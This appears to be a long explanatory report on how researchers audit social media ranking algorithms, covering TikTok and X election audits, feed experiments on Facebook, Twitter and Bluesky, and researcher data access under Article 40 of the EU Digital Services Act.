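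TikTok may also have signals that only it can see, such as how long people watch each video. The researchers estimated how strong a hidden signal would have to be. Among the public measures, a combined engagement score favoured Republican videos most, and that advantage would have to be 9.4 times as large to account for the skew. A weak hidden signal is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the estimate can't rule out a strong one, and predicted watch time could be very important in a video feed.

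The data offer little support for a high value weight on comments as the mechanism, although an outsider might suspect one given Facebook's experience. Supportive partisan videos drew more comments per view than attacks did. This is only a hint, because the formula would use predicted comments rather than actual ones.

The 2025 preprint *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* reported "a significant Republican bias in TikTok's recommendation algorithm". The published paper is more cautious. It uses the word "skew" and acknowledges that the data can't determine whether the cause was TikTok's rules, the supply of videos or something else.

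The experiment therefore doesn't show how heavily TikTok weights any signal or what the company intended. TikTok could have boosted Republican videos, or its model could have learned that viewers it classed as similar to the Democratic accounts kept watching attacks on Democrats. TikTok could run an A/B test to determine which explanation is correct.

### A different result in 2025 and 2026

In a later audit, *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026) ran 68 test accounts that simulated an interest in US politics, vaccination, climate change, the flat-earth theory or cooking. On US politics, the feeds gradually moved towards left-leaning videos, the opposite direction to the drift in the earlier study, though the two studies differed in several ways.

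| | Ibrahim and colleagues | Pecher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | April to November 2024 | September 2025 and January 2026 |
| Access to TikTok | App on phones | Website |
| Training | Videos from partisan channels | Videos found by searching for the topic |
| Behaviour in the feed | Watched each video for up to 10 seconds | Watched matching videos in full, liked and bookmarked them, and skipped the rest |

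Pecher and colleagues suggest that political events in the United States may explain the drift. TikTok may also have changed its system, or the accounts' more active behaviour may have produced a different feed. Running both designs at the same time would show how much the method affects the results, but nobody can rerun the second design on TikTok as it was in 2024.

Personalisation also varied by topic. TikTok adapted more strongly to an interest in cooking than to one in vaccination, climate change or the flat-earth theory. For some of these topics, including vaccination and climate change, it tended to steer accounts towards neutral material. US politics was the exception, as TikTok personalised it strongly. An audit that covered only politics or averaged over all the topics would have missed these differences.

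Labelling errors matter more in the active design than in the passive one. Pecher and colleagues used a language model to decide which videos each account should like. In a test on 50 videos about US politics, it identified the political stance correctly 94% of the time. A mislabelled video makes the final count less accurate in either design, but an active account that likes the wrong video also sends TikTok a false signal, which can change what the account sees next.

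On X, the political lean of a feed seems to depend on the age of the account, so a single figure for the whole platform would not describe new or established accounts well. Pecher and colleagues summarise a study from the 2024 election in which new accounts received more right-leaning posts, while established accounts mostly received posts from their own side.

### From test accounts to people

A test-account audit provides strong evidence about what a platform shows to an account that behaves in a specified way, but it doesn't measure how many people behave that way. Ibrahim and colleagues' accounts gave an age in the early twenties, watched hundreds of partisan videos before anything else, and existed for a week. Baumann and colleagues' accounts followed the creator of every matching video, which few people do.

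Political videos may also be a small part of what people see. Ge, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Exposure to news and political content on TikTok*, ran about 200 accounts around the same election and recorded over 217,000 different videos. Even accounts that engaged only with news and politics received, on average, fewer than 0.30 news videos and about 1.60 other political videos per session. Ibrahim and colleagues measured the balance within political material, so the skew they found can be large even when most of the feed is not political.

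Ibrahim and colleagues surveyed 1,008 American TikTok users to see whether real users noticed the skew. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to report an increase in videos favouring their own party. This is consistent with the audit but adds little support for it, because the sample was not representative. The questions also covered the 12 months from March 2024, which included Donald Trump's victory and return to office. Republicans might have described their feeds more favourably after that even if the balance of videos had stayed the same.

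Ibrahim and colleagues recommend combining test accounts with data from real users, as Hosseinmardi and colleagues did for YouTube. This makes the accounts' behaviour more realistic, but studying unusual viewers this way requires a very large panel. That study started with the browsing records of 87,988 people, and the group that watched the most far-right videos contained just 17 histories.

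## Experiments with real users

Test accounts can record what a feed shows, but not how it changes people's opinions or habits. To measure that, researchers have to compare people who use a ranking formula with people who don't, and they can't simply compare users who chose different feeds. On X in 2023, people who had picked the chronological feed were older, more often college-educated and more likely to come for hard news than people on the default feed, so their opinions might have differed whatever X showed them.

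Researchers can run their own A/B test by randomly assigning users to different feeds, so that the groups start out alike on average, even in ways nobody measured. The test captures the combined effect of the whole ranking formula, and researchers can run it without knowing the formula. But they can't tell from the result which parts of the formula caused any difference.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

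*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on US users of X in the summer of 2023. The researchers recruited people through the polling company YouGov and paid them to use either the algorithmic "For you" feed or the chronological "Following" feed for about seven weeks. The final survey had 4,965 respondents.

Before the experiment, 76% of participants had used the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one, so the researchers could measure the effects of both switching the algorithm on and switching it off. The table gives the difference, in percentage points, between people who switched and people who stayed on the same feed.

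| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Uses X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Prioritises issues that matter to Republicans, such as immigration and crime | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considers the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

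Every difference in the first column is statistically significant, and none in the second is. The researchers also combined all the questions about policy and current events into one index. Switching the algorithm on moved this index 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, enough to take someone from the 50th percentile of the group to about the 55th.

Seven weeks of the algorithm changed some people's views on current issues but not their party loyalties. A combined measure of partisanship and affective polarization (hostility towards the opposing party) changed by only −0.004 standard deviations. The shifts in opinion appeared mainly among Republicans and independents, although the sample was too small to compare political groups reliably.

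About 85% of participants said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time. The main analysis compared people by assignment, because those who ignored the instructions may have differed from those who followed them. This makes the estimates conservative. If 15% of each group used the other feed, use would differ between the groups by 70 percentage points, and the estimate would be about 70% of the full effect.

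### Why switching it off changed nothing

Switching the algorithmic feed off moved the index of opinions by +0.017, which is indistinguishable from zero. If it had simply reversed the shift, the index would have moved by about −0.12. A shortage of participants can't explain the missing effect, because about three times as many people started on the algorithmic feed as on the chronological one.

Gauthier and colleagues found a likely reason in the accounts people followed. Some participants ran a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the algorithmic feeds and 14.6% of the chronological ones, while the share of liberal posts was almost the same in both. Political activists supplied 27.3% of posts in the algorithmic feeds and 21.5% in the chronological ones, while news organisations supplied 11.3% and 26.7%.

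People who switched the algorithm on began to follow more conservative activists. By the end of the experiment, the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher even in their chronological feeds than in those of people who had never switched. Longtime users of the algorithm had presumably followed such accounts already, and they kept following the same accounts after switching it off.

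A chronological feed is not a neutral baseline for an audit, because it shows posts from accounts a person follows, and the algorithm may have introduced them to some of those accounts.

There is less evidence for this explanation than for the change in opinions. The researchers had lists of followed accounts for only 556 of the people who started on the chronological feed, so the difference of 3.7 points amounts to about ten people. People who had chosen a chronological feed may also react differently to an algorithm. Adjusting for age, education and other characteristics did not change the results, but the researchers couldn't rule out differences in personality, such as a desire for control.

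The experiment also does not show why conservative posts gained. The weights Twitter had published that spring included none for politics, but a formula without one can still favour a political side if that side's posts attract more reactions. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, favoured this explanation in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026). He thought the algorithm promoted engaging political content, which happened to be more conservative at the time. But a deliberate boost could have produced the same survey results. X has replaced its ranking system since 2023, so the figures may not describe the current feed.

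### The Facebook and Instagram experiments of 2020

An earlier experiment had seemed to show that feed algorithms have no political effect. Academics and Meta employees moved randomly chosen, consenting Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed from September 24 to December 23, 2020, around the US presidential election. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) reported in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* that these users spent substantially less time on the platforms.

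Participants' feeds changed in several ways at once. On both platforms they saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook they also saw less uncivil language and more posts from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. Yet the researchers detected no change in political attitudes or polarization.

Participants in 2020 switched from an algorithmic feed to a chronological one, and the X experiment also found no detectable effect in that direction. Neither result rules out that the algorithm had influence in earlier years, when people were deciding whom to follow.

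Both experiments also changed only the participants' feeds, so, like Facebook's own A/B tests, they would have missed any effect of the algorithm on what politicians and publishers write.

The 2020 project included narrower tests of individual parts of the feed. Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* lists one on reshares and another on posts from like-minded sources. The researchers found no effect on political beliefs or polarization in either test. The project also paid some people to leave the platforms, so that test could not isolate the effect of the ranking formula. Leaving appeared to reduce support for Trump, but the result did not meet the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance.

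### A comparison feed that changed midway

In September 2024 *Science* published a critique of the experiment with chronological feeds, which it had also published. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Meta had introduced 63 emergency or "break-glass" changes to Facebook's feed around the election, some of which pushed down untrustworthy news. The experiment compared the chronological feed with this algorithmic feed, so one of the two feeds changed while the experiment was running.

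Guess and colleagues reported that untrustworthy content made up a 40.9% smaller share of the algorithmic feed than of the chronological one. Bagchi and colleagues estimated how much of this gap was temporary, using a separate Meta dataset of views of links to more than a thousand news sources. They found that the share of views going to untrustworthy sources was about 24% lower between November 3, 2020, and March 8, 2021.

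By a rough calculation, the usual algorithm would still have shown less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed, but by a smaller margin. Suppose such content made up 10% of the chronological feed and therefore 5.9% of the algorithmic one, which is 41% less. The period of lower views covered 51 of the experiment's 91 days. If the emergency changes cut the algorithmic feed's share by 24% on those days, the usual algorithm would have averaged 6.8%, or 32% less than the chronological feed. If they had the same effect on all 91 days, the difference would have been 22%.

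The 24% is itself uncertain because it comes from comparing different periods, not randomly assigned groups, and the election changed both the news and the ranking. The two teams also defined untrustworthy content differently. Bagchi and colleagues rated the news source, while the original researchers counted any post by a user with two or more reports.

The original researchers replied that their results had always concerned the algorithm in use at the time and that their conclusions stood, according to Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation*. They had warned in their paper, in general terms, that a different ranking system might have given different results. But none of the original publications explicitly mentioned the emergency measures, according to *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer*, part of a later exchange about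 industry control of such research.

It is less clear what the academics knew. Meta said it had been open about the measures. Michael Wagner, the independent observer appointed by the project, said Facebook had announced the changes publicly but the researchers had not discussed them much. The journal's editors responded with an editorial, *Context matters in social media* (Thorp and Vinson, 2024). They wanted the caveat to be more prominent than it would have been in a letter below the paper, according to a Wall Street Journal report excerpted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*.

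### Auditing a formula that changes during the test

The emergency changes did not undo the random assignment. Both groups lived through the same weeks, so the difference between them is still a valid average for the period. If the algorithm changed on November 3, then

measured gap = (40 × gap before + 51 × gap after) / 91

The researchers could no longer give a single, stable description of what they had compared. Their result reflects a mixture of at least two versions of "Facebook's algorithm", in proportions that depend on how long each was in use during the study.

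Researchers who know the date of a ranking change can compare the two groups' content separately before and after it, because the groups remain randomly assigned throughout. They can't do this for opinions if they measure opinions only at the end. Frequent surveys, regular copies of both groups' feeds, and a dated list of ranking changes from the platform would help.

No such list exists for 2020, and the public still doesn't know the timing and effects of most of the 63 changes. One change with a known number, the cap on the boost for live video, came in January 2021, after the experiment. Bagchi and colleagues note that the researchers had registered their plans in advance, but platforms don't register changes to their algorithms, so a company that knows it is being studied could alter its feed to look better. The critique contains no evidence that Meta did this, and the election itself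 gave the company a reason to change its feed.

Working without the platform removes that advance warning, but the platform can still change its algorithm during a study. Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that X could have done so during their seven-week experiment without their knowledge.

### What people engage with and what they say they want

A whole-feed experiment can also test whether users themselves think a formula serves them well. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) ran such a test on Twitter in February 2023, in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025). A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the algorithm had chosen for each participant, and the researchers obtained the ten latest tweets from accounts that person followed. The 806 participants then answered questions about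 all of these tweets in random order, and some participants did so on several occasions.

Each person judged both feeds, so the researchers didn't need separate groups. But this design measures only immediate reactions to tweets, not changes in opinion over weeks. The table shows, in standard deviations, how the algorithm's choices differed from the chronological ones.

| | All tweets | Political tweets only |
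|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

People said they slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets overall, but they liked the political tweets it chose less than those in the chronological feed. The algorithm's selection also contained more hostility towards political opponents and left readers feeling worse about the other side. Twitter's own tests had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site, which was the company's measure of success.

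The researchers then built a third feed from each person's roughly 20 tweets. They scored a tweet 1 if the person wanted to see more like it, 0 if the person was indifferent and −1 if the person wanted to see less, and kept the top ten. This feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's. It was also less hostile, but mostly because it dropped attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without such hostility, the feed became much less hostile and did not show people more from their own side.

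Someone therefore still has to choose what to value when stated preferences replace engagement. The test also used a very small pool of posts, and the algorithm had picked about half of them. A platform could search thousands of candidates for respectful posts from the other side.

This study, too, may reflect an unusual period, because the researchers collected tweets from February 11 to 27, the month of the reported boost to Elon Musk's posts.

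### Re-ranking posts in the browser

To isolate the effect of one factor, researchers have to change it while leaving the rest of the feed alone. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues found a way to do this without X's help. *Science* published the final version as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025).

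Participants installed an extension that intercepted their "For You" feed when they opened X on a computer. It sent the posts to the researchers' server, where a language model checked political posts for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and support for partisan violence. A post that expressed at least four of these attitudes counted as hostile. The server then returned the reordered feed after a delay of about three seconds, which was the same for everyone.

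The experiment ran for ten days in the summer of 2024, and 1,256 people completed it. The extension left feeds unchanged for the first three days. In one trial, it then moved hostile posts far down the feed for a random half of participants. In the other, it added hostile posts that matched the participant's politics. The researchers couldn't search all the posts on X, so they took the added posts from other participants' feeds.

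| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Change in exposure to hostile posts | −91.2% | +23.1% |
| Warmth towards the other party, 0–100 scale | +2.11 | −2.48 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.15 to 4.06 | −4.79 to −0.17 |

Piccardi and colleagues compare these shifts to about three years of growth in hostility between American partisans, at its long-term rate. The shifts sound large for a week's treatment, but their confidence intervals nearly include zero, and nobody knows how long the effect lasted. The two effects were about the same size even though the changes in exposure were very different, so warmth may not change in proportion to the number of hostile posts people see.

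These results are compatible with the X feed experiment, which found no effect on polarization. Turning on X's algorithm changed many things at once and raised the share of political posts by only about 4 percentage points, whereas the extension removed nearly all of one especially divisive kind of post. In terms of the general formula, the extension added a severe demotion for hostile posts after X had finished ranking. Its results show what such a demotion would do, but not how much X's own weights had been promoting those posts.

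The evidence is mixed on whether the demotion reduces engagement on X. The 2024 version of the paper found no significant effect, although people shown fewer hostile posts liked 4.15% of posts, compared with 4.96% in the control group. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, which covers the published version, reports that these people spent slightly less time on X and gave fewer likes. A company that judged the change by engagement alone might reject it.

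### Formulas the researchers wrote themselves

Researchers can avoid the problem of an unknown formula by writing their own. The social network Bluesky lets outsiders build feeds, and William Brady of Northwestern University and colleagues used this to assign 2,000 Republicans and Democrats to one of three feeds around the 2024 election. One ranked posts by engagement, one was chronological, and one was more varied and limited extreme content. Compared with the chronological feed, the engagement feed increased moral outrage and political content by roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it, according to Northwestern University's *Detox for social media*. The varied feed reduced such content without spoiling people's experience, Northwestern University (2026) also reports.

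Nobody could secretly change these formulas during the study, but they were not X's or Facebook's formulas, and the setting was unusual. One referee whose report appears in *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (2026) thought the plan would isolate the effect of each feed cleanly but make the study much less realistic. Participants would be using anonymous accounts on an unfamiliar network, without their friends and family.

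Another referee doubted that the planned sample of 1,600 was large enough to detect changes in attitudes. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d standard deviations in a simple comparison, researchers need about

n = 15.7 / d²

people in each group. An effect of 0.10 takes about 1,600 per group, and one of 0.03 takes about 17,400. Surveying the same people repeatedly lowers these numbers, but small effects remain expensive to find.

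They also seem to be typical. In another experiment around the 2024 election, researchers randomly assigned 9,386 people to a control group or to one of five alternative rankings, which changed their feeds on three platforms for six months. The resulting paper, *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, reports that the rankings reduced affective polarization by 0.03 standard deviations. If reordering a whole feed has an effect this small, the effect of a single value weight would usually be too small for outsiders to measure, though not for a platform with hundreds of millions of users.

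### Single factors, whole formulas and consent

| Experiment | What changed | Scope | Who had to agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gauthier and colleagues | X's algorithm on or off | Whole formula | Participants |
| Guess and colleagues | Facebook's and Instagram's algorithms off | Whole formula | Participants and Meta |
| Reshares and like-minded sources, 2020 | One kind of content | One factor | Participants and Meta |
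| Milli and colleagues | Twitter's selection compared with two others | Whole formula | Participants |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Position or number of hostile posts | One factor | Participants |
| Bluesky feeds | The researchers' own formulas | Whole formula, fully known | Participants |

The browser experiment changed one factor only in a loose sense. Each hostile post expressed at least four of eight attitudes, and moving these posts down also moved others up.

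Participants in all of these studies gave informed consent, and requiring consent affects who takes part. The browser experiment admitted only people who used X on a computer, were willing to install software for $20 and already saw a certain amount of political content. Participants in the X feed experiment used the site at least several times a month. Occasional users, and people who would never let researchers record their feeds, may respond differently.

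Meta's agreement gave the 2020 researchers access that outsiders lacked, including the ability to remove one component of the feed on Meta's servers. Meta funded the work and supplied 12 of the chronological-feed paper's co-authors, but had no right to approve the paper before publication. It kept control of the live algorithm throughout.

The independent teams didn't need a platform's permission, but they still depended on its design. The X experiment was possible because X offered a chronological setting, and Milli and colleagues got their chronological tweets through Twitter's data service. An extension can rearrange only the posts X sends to the browser. It can't restore a post X filtered out or recalculate the feed with a lower weight on replies. Finding out whether that weight helped conservative activists in 2023 would have required X to run its ranking on live users with both the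 actual weight and a lower one.

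## Researchers' legal right to platform data in the EU

X may already have records that bear on such questions, and EU law gives researchers a way to ask for them. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), passed in 2022, requires the largest platforms and search engines to share data with researchers who study "systemic risks" in the EU. These include illegal content and harm to elections, fundamental rights or public health. The article covers services that have more than 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated. According to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026), the Commission designated ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox in August 2026.

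To qualify, a project has to help explain one of these risks or assess what a company has done to reduce it, so curiosity about a ranking formula is not enough. A study of whether giving comments a high weight in ranking spreads false claims before an election would qualify, at least in principle.

### Two routes

| | Public data, Article 40(12) | Non-public data, Article 40(4) |
|---|---|---|
| Who handles the application | The platform | A national regulator |
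| Who can apply | Researchers, including those at non-profit groups | Researchers affiliated to a research organisation |
| Typical data | Public posts and comments | Recommendation histories, internal documents |

Public data can show what people posted and how many reactions each post got. Researchers could use it to build a comparison feed, but the data doesn't show who saw a post or how the system scored it.

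Even public data has been hard to get. The Weizenbaum Institute, a German research centre, reported that in the first year researchers faced inconsistent application forms, stalling by platforms and poor data. By one count, X rejected about three-quarters of applications, while TikTok approved about three-quarters. Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, surveyed researchers in spring 2025 for its *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025). Of the 27 who had applied to a platform's existing access programme, two had received everything they asked for, 16 had received part of it and nine had received nothing.

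The Commission has opened proceedings over access to public data against X, Meta, TikTok and AliExpress, according to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025). AliExpress made binding commitments in June 2025, and in October the Commission provisionally found TikTok and Meta in breach.

In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the DSA. It found that X's terms barred eligible researchers from collecting public data themselves, for example with automated tools, and that X's application process put unnecessary obstacles in their way. The fine also covered two other breaches, concerning X's blue checkmarks and its archive of advertisements. In July 2026 the Commission approved X's plan for complying, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026). The case shows that the Commission will punish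 a company for obstructing researchers' access to public data, but it didn't test whether a company must hand over anything from inside its ranking system.

### From application to access

The second route became usable in late October 2025, when the European Commission opened an online portal for applications. The detailed rules are in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050*.

Applicants must meet seven conditions. They must be affiliated with a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, and commit to publishing their results free of charge. They must also disclose their funding, show that they can keep the data secure, justify the data and period requested, and show that the project concerns systemic risk. They must apply separately for each platform, even within one project.

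Researchers based in the EU can apply to their own country's regulator, which makes an initial assessment. The regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base then makes the final decision. That country is usually Ireland, which in September 2025 was responsible for 15 of the 25 designated services.

The deciding regulator has 80 working days to refuse the application or send the platform a "reasoned request", though it can take longer if it explains why. The request specifies when access begins and ends and how researchers will get the data. The regulator publishes a summary on the portal, so other researchers can see what it has approved.

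The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes. The law, as reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 40 DSA*, allows this only if the platform doesn't have access to the data or if sharing the data would seriously weaken the security of its service or the protection of confidential information, "in particular trade secrets". The platform must also propose an alternative, and the regulator has another 15 days to decide.

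If the platform still disagrees, it has five working days to ask for mediation, at its own expense. The regulator can decline. If it accepts, the two sides have 20 working days from the platform's request to choose a mediator and begin, and the mediation can last up to 40 more. If mediation fails, the regulator's decision stands. The platform can also go to court at any point.

If every step takes its full time, these limits add up to 145 working days and 30 calendar days, or nearly eight months, not counting any extension or lawsuit. X changed its weights so often in 2026 that a researcher who asked only for the current weights would probably receive an outdated list. A useful request would therefore have to cover past values and their dates.

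The researcher may then receive files or have to work inside a secure processing environment, a controlled computer system from which the data can't be copied. Platforms must also supply the documentation needed to understand the data, such as codebooks and changelogs (dated records of changes).

### What a request could reveal about ranking

Neither the DSA nor the delegated regulation mentions value weights or ranking scores, though some of the regulation's examples of data that researchers can request are similar.

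| Data | What it could show | How it compares with the regulation's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Posts each user saw, and how they reacted | Which people saw which kinds of post | Listed |
| Predictions and scores for each candidate post | How much each term added, and whether a missing post scored badly or was never a candidate | Not named, but close to "data related to content recommendations" |
| Results of A/B tests | The effect of changing one weight | Listed for tests of new features before launch |
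| Dated values of weights, boosts and demotions | Which version of the formula was in force | Changelogs listed for moderation systems |

Researchers can ask for data beyond these examples. According to Coimisiún na Meán's *Article 40 DSA* (2025), applicants who meet the conditions can request any type of data. But they would have to argue for some items, because a company might say, for instance, that a new comment weight is not a "new feature". A history of demotions fits the example of moderation records better than a history of value weights does, because demotion is a form of content moderation under the DSA.

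Stored predictions would be especially useful. In the earlier example of the holiday photograph and the parking quarrel, someone with the predictions could calculate that the quarrel ranks first when a comment is worth 10 and second when it is worth 2. The same calculation over many real feeds would show which posts a lower comment weight would have favoured, but not how people would have responded to the new order.

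The amount of data could be a problem. At Facebook's published average of more than 1,000 scored posts per user per day, a request for 10,000 users over 30 days would cover about 300 million posts. With 100 predictions per post, it would include about 30 billion numbers. The applicant must show that all of this data is necessary, and the platform may not have kept it. If the data doesn't exist, the platform has a valid ground to ask for the request to be amended.

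For the same reason, a researcher can't use Article 40(4) to require a platform to run a new experiment. A researcher studying whether the weight X gives replies helped conservative activists could ask for the results of any past test of that weight, but X would have nothing to hand over if it had never run one.

### Guessing what exists

Applicants must describe the data they want, including its format and scope, before they have seen any of it. Researchers therefore have to imagine what form a platform's non-public data might take, according to the notes by Bruns (2026), *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, on a September 2026 conference talk by Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute. This can be hard. Before the Facebook leak, for example, an outsider would have had little reason to suspect that the formula contained "downstream MSI", a separate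 term for comments on later reshares, and wouldn't have known what to call it.

Platforms are supposed to publish data catalogues that describe what data they hold and how it is organised. The catalogues should cover, in particular, data related to the risks each company has identified in its own annual assessment. They don't have to be complete, partly because a public inventory could create security or privacy risks. Researchers can also ask for data that isn't listed.

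This gives a company a lot of influence over what outsiders know to ask for. If the company doesn't treat the weight on comments as a risk in its assessment, its catalogue may never mention that weight. According to Bruns, Weller described the catalogues so far as underdeveloped and "highly superficial". GESIS was preparing a public monitor to track them.

Companies and researchers also disagree about how specific a request should be. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, companies fear "fishing expeditions", meaning broad requests without a clear research question. Researchers reply that if they have to name everything in advance, they will find only the risks they already suspect. Facebook's unlimited scores support the researchers' argument. Demotions failed for posts that scored a billion, but nobody would have requested data on this because even Facebook's staff didn't know about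 it until 2019. However, a regulator can't judge whether a request for everything about ranking is proportionate. Researchers might satisfy both sides by first requesting a small sample of complete scoring records and then applying again for specific fields, although they would have to go through the procedure twice.

The meaning of "data", which the law doesn't define, is also disputed. Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, argues that platforms use this gap to limit the word to aggregated, anonymised and predefined datasets. Aggregates could be misleading about ranking, as averages of Pinterest's learned weights would be.

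### An early refusal

Catalina Goanta, a legal scholar, and Anda Iamnitchi, a computer scientist, applied with a colleague on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened. They describe the outcome in *If at first you don't succeed*. The team wanted to study how paid influencers and live streams had spread political content on TikTok around Romania's 2024 presidential election. It asked for public posts that were hard to obtain through TikTok's existing research tool. It also asked for non-public data, including reports by users, records of reshares outside the platform and internal moderation guidelines, but not for ranking weights.

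The team applied through the Dutch regulator. On 19 February 2026 the Irish regulator refused the request, having found that it failed five of the seven conditions:

- The team had not proved its status, because its documents were not in an official language of the deciding regulator, which accepts only English and Irish.
- It had not said enough about its independence from commercial interests.
- It had not shown that it could meet the security and confidentiality requirements.
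- It had not justified the data and the periods it asked for.
- It had not explained what it would publish and how that would protect personal data.

The applicants worked at two Dutch universities, and two of them had already taken part in a pilot project on Article 40. Their plans for handling data followed the standards that had won them research grants. They concluded that they had treated a legal procedure like a grant application, and that future applicants should involve their university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start.

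The team also accepted that it had applied too soon, before regulators had published much of their guidance. The Irish guidance came out in February 2026. MLex's *Irish regulator clarifies application process for DSA researcher data access* (2026) appeared the day after the team received its refusal.

Some of these faults, such as the language of a document, are easy to correct. The fourth would be harder for someone studying a ranking formula, because they would have to justify each field in a database whose contents are secret.

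### Applications and approvals

The Irish regulator's survey had suggested much higher demand. It drew 116 responses, and 103 researchers planned to submit 602 applications in total within a year, 448 of them in the first six months. Of those surveyed, 55% expected to request data about a platform's systems or governance, the category most likely to include ranking rules. The regulator called the demand figures indicative because the procedure was so new. It had also distributed the survey through research networks, where interest was probably higher than average.

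By 19 May 2026, almost seven months after the portal opened, regulators across the EU had received 49 applications, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026), an account of a meeting with the platforms. That was about 11% of the number those researchers alone had planned for the first six months. Most concerned social media, with a focus on risks such as illegal content, advertising transparency and AI features. A Commission official said that week that no researcher had yet obtained access, according to Brandstätter's *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (2026).

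Researchers had foreseen some of the obstacles. In the survey, 58% named funding as a barrier, 47% the application process and 43% the fear of legal, personal or safety repercussions from studying the platforms. Pierri, Araujo and colleagues (2025) write in *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* that funders often want to know that a project has its data, but few researchers can spend months on a data access application without funding.

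As of 16 September 2026, regulators had approved no applications under Article 40(4), according to Bruns's notes on Weller's talk. By then, the normal limit of 80 working days had passed for every application in the May count. Regulators must therefore have refused those applications, taken extra time or missed the deadline, unless the applicants had withdrawn them. Weller said regulators went through several rounds of questions with applicants before considering approval.

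Regulators were still introducing the procedure to researchers in the autumn. Slovenia's communications regulator scheduled an information session for 2 December, according to Hunsky's notice *AKOS* (2026).

No platform had received a reasoned request by September, so none had been required to decide whether to hand over scores or weights, and no regulator had ruled on a claim that they were trade secrets. The low number of applications and the lack of approvals therefore don't show that the law is too weak to reach ranking data.

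### Privacy, security and trade secrets

While the Commission was drafting the rules, platforms argued that their data was highly sensitive and that researchers might handle it carelessly. According to Bruns's notes, Weller replied that the same companies regularly sell such data. That is a good answer for public posts, but it is less convincing for a record of everything a person saw and how they reacted, which could reveal their health or politics even without a name attached.

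Privacy is a weak reason to withhold the formula itself, because a list of value weights contains no personal data. Security is a more serious concern, because a publisher who knew the threshold in a rule like X's unused "negativity" penalty could try to stay just below it. That is a reason not to publish such numbers, but a vetted researcher would receive them under confidentiality rules.

Trade secrecy is the objection most likely to matter for weights and scores. The law allows a platform to cite it when asking for a data request to be amended. Under the European Commission's delegated regulation, commercial considerations should not lead to automatic refusal but should change how researchers get the data, for example by adding security requirements. When a platform raises the objection, the regulator must consider the likelihood and severity of the harm and how far the planned safeguards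 would prevent it. Researchers could, for instance, examine the weights inside a secure processing environment that records everything they do.

X published its ranking weights in August 2026, which makes it harder to argue that disclosing such weights would be ruinous. But X may have less to lose than other platforms, since much of its ranking now depends on a large model that it has not released. Google could also repeat its argument from the antitrust case that a large enough log of searches and clicks would reveal its signals. That argument, however, was about disclosure to rivals, whereas vetted researchers must be independent of commercial interests.

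In meetings with researchers, some platforms offered, as an alternative, to test hypotheses that the researchers proposed. Pierri and colleagues reject this because the company would keep control of the evidence. They cite Meta's 2020 election study, whose papers didn't mention temporary changes to the feed. Przemyslaw Grabowicz, one of Pierri's co-authors, also co-wrote the critique that drew attention to those changes. They add that other platforms hinted at legal action against researchers.

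The offer has one advantage over Article 40(4), because a platform can run a live experiment and a researcher with a data file can't. To trust the result, outsiders would need the full test records and a dated list of every other ranking change made during the test. A researcher could request both under Article 40(4). Article 40 also lets regulators, but not researchers, order a company to explain how its recommender system works.

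### Limits on using the data

Approved researchers can use the data only for the project in their application. They can't share it with anyone outside the approved team, including journal peer reviewers. They must apply again to add a team member or to use the same data for another project.

These rules protect users and trade secrets, but they make findings about a ranking formula hard to check. Suppose a team reports that a demotion failed for 3% of the posts it should have affected. A reviewer couldn't rerun the calculation. Another team would need its own approval, and by the time it got that, the platform might have changed the demotion or deleted the old scores. Goanta and Iamnitchi suggest that research on highly sensitive data may need new forms of peer review.

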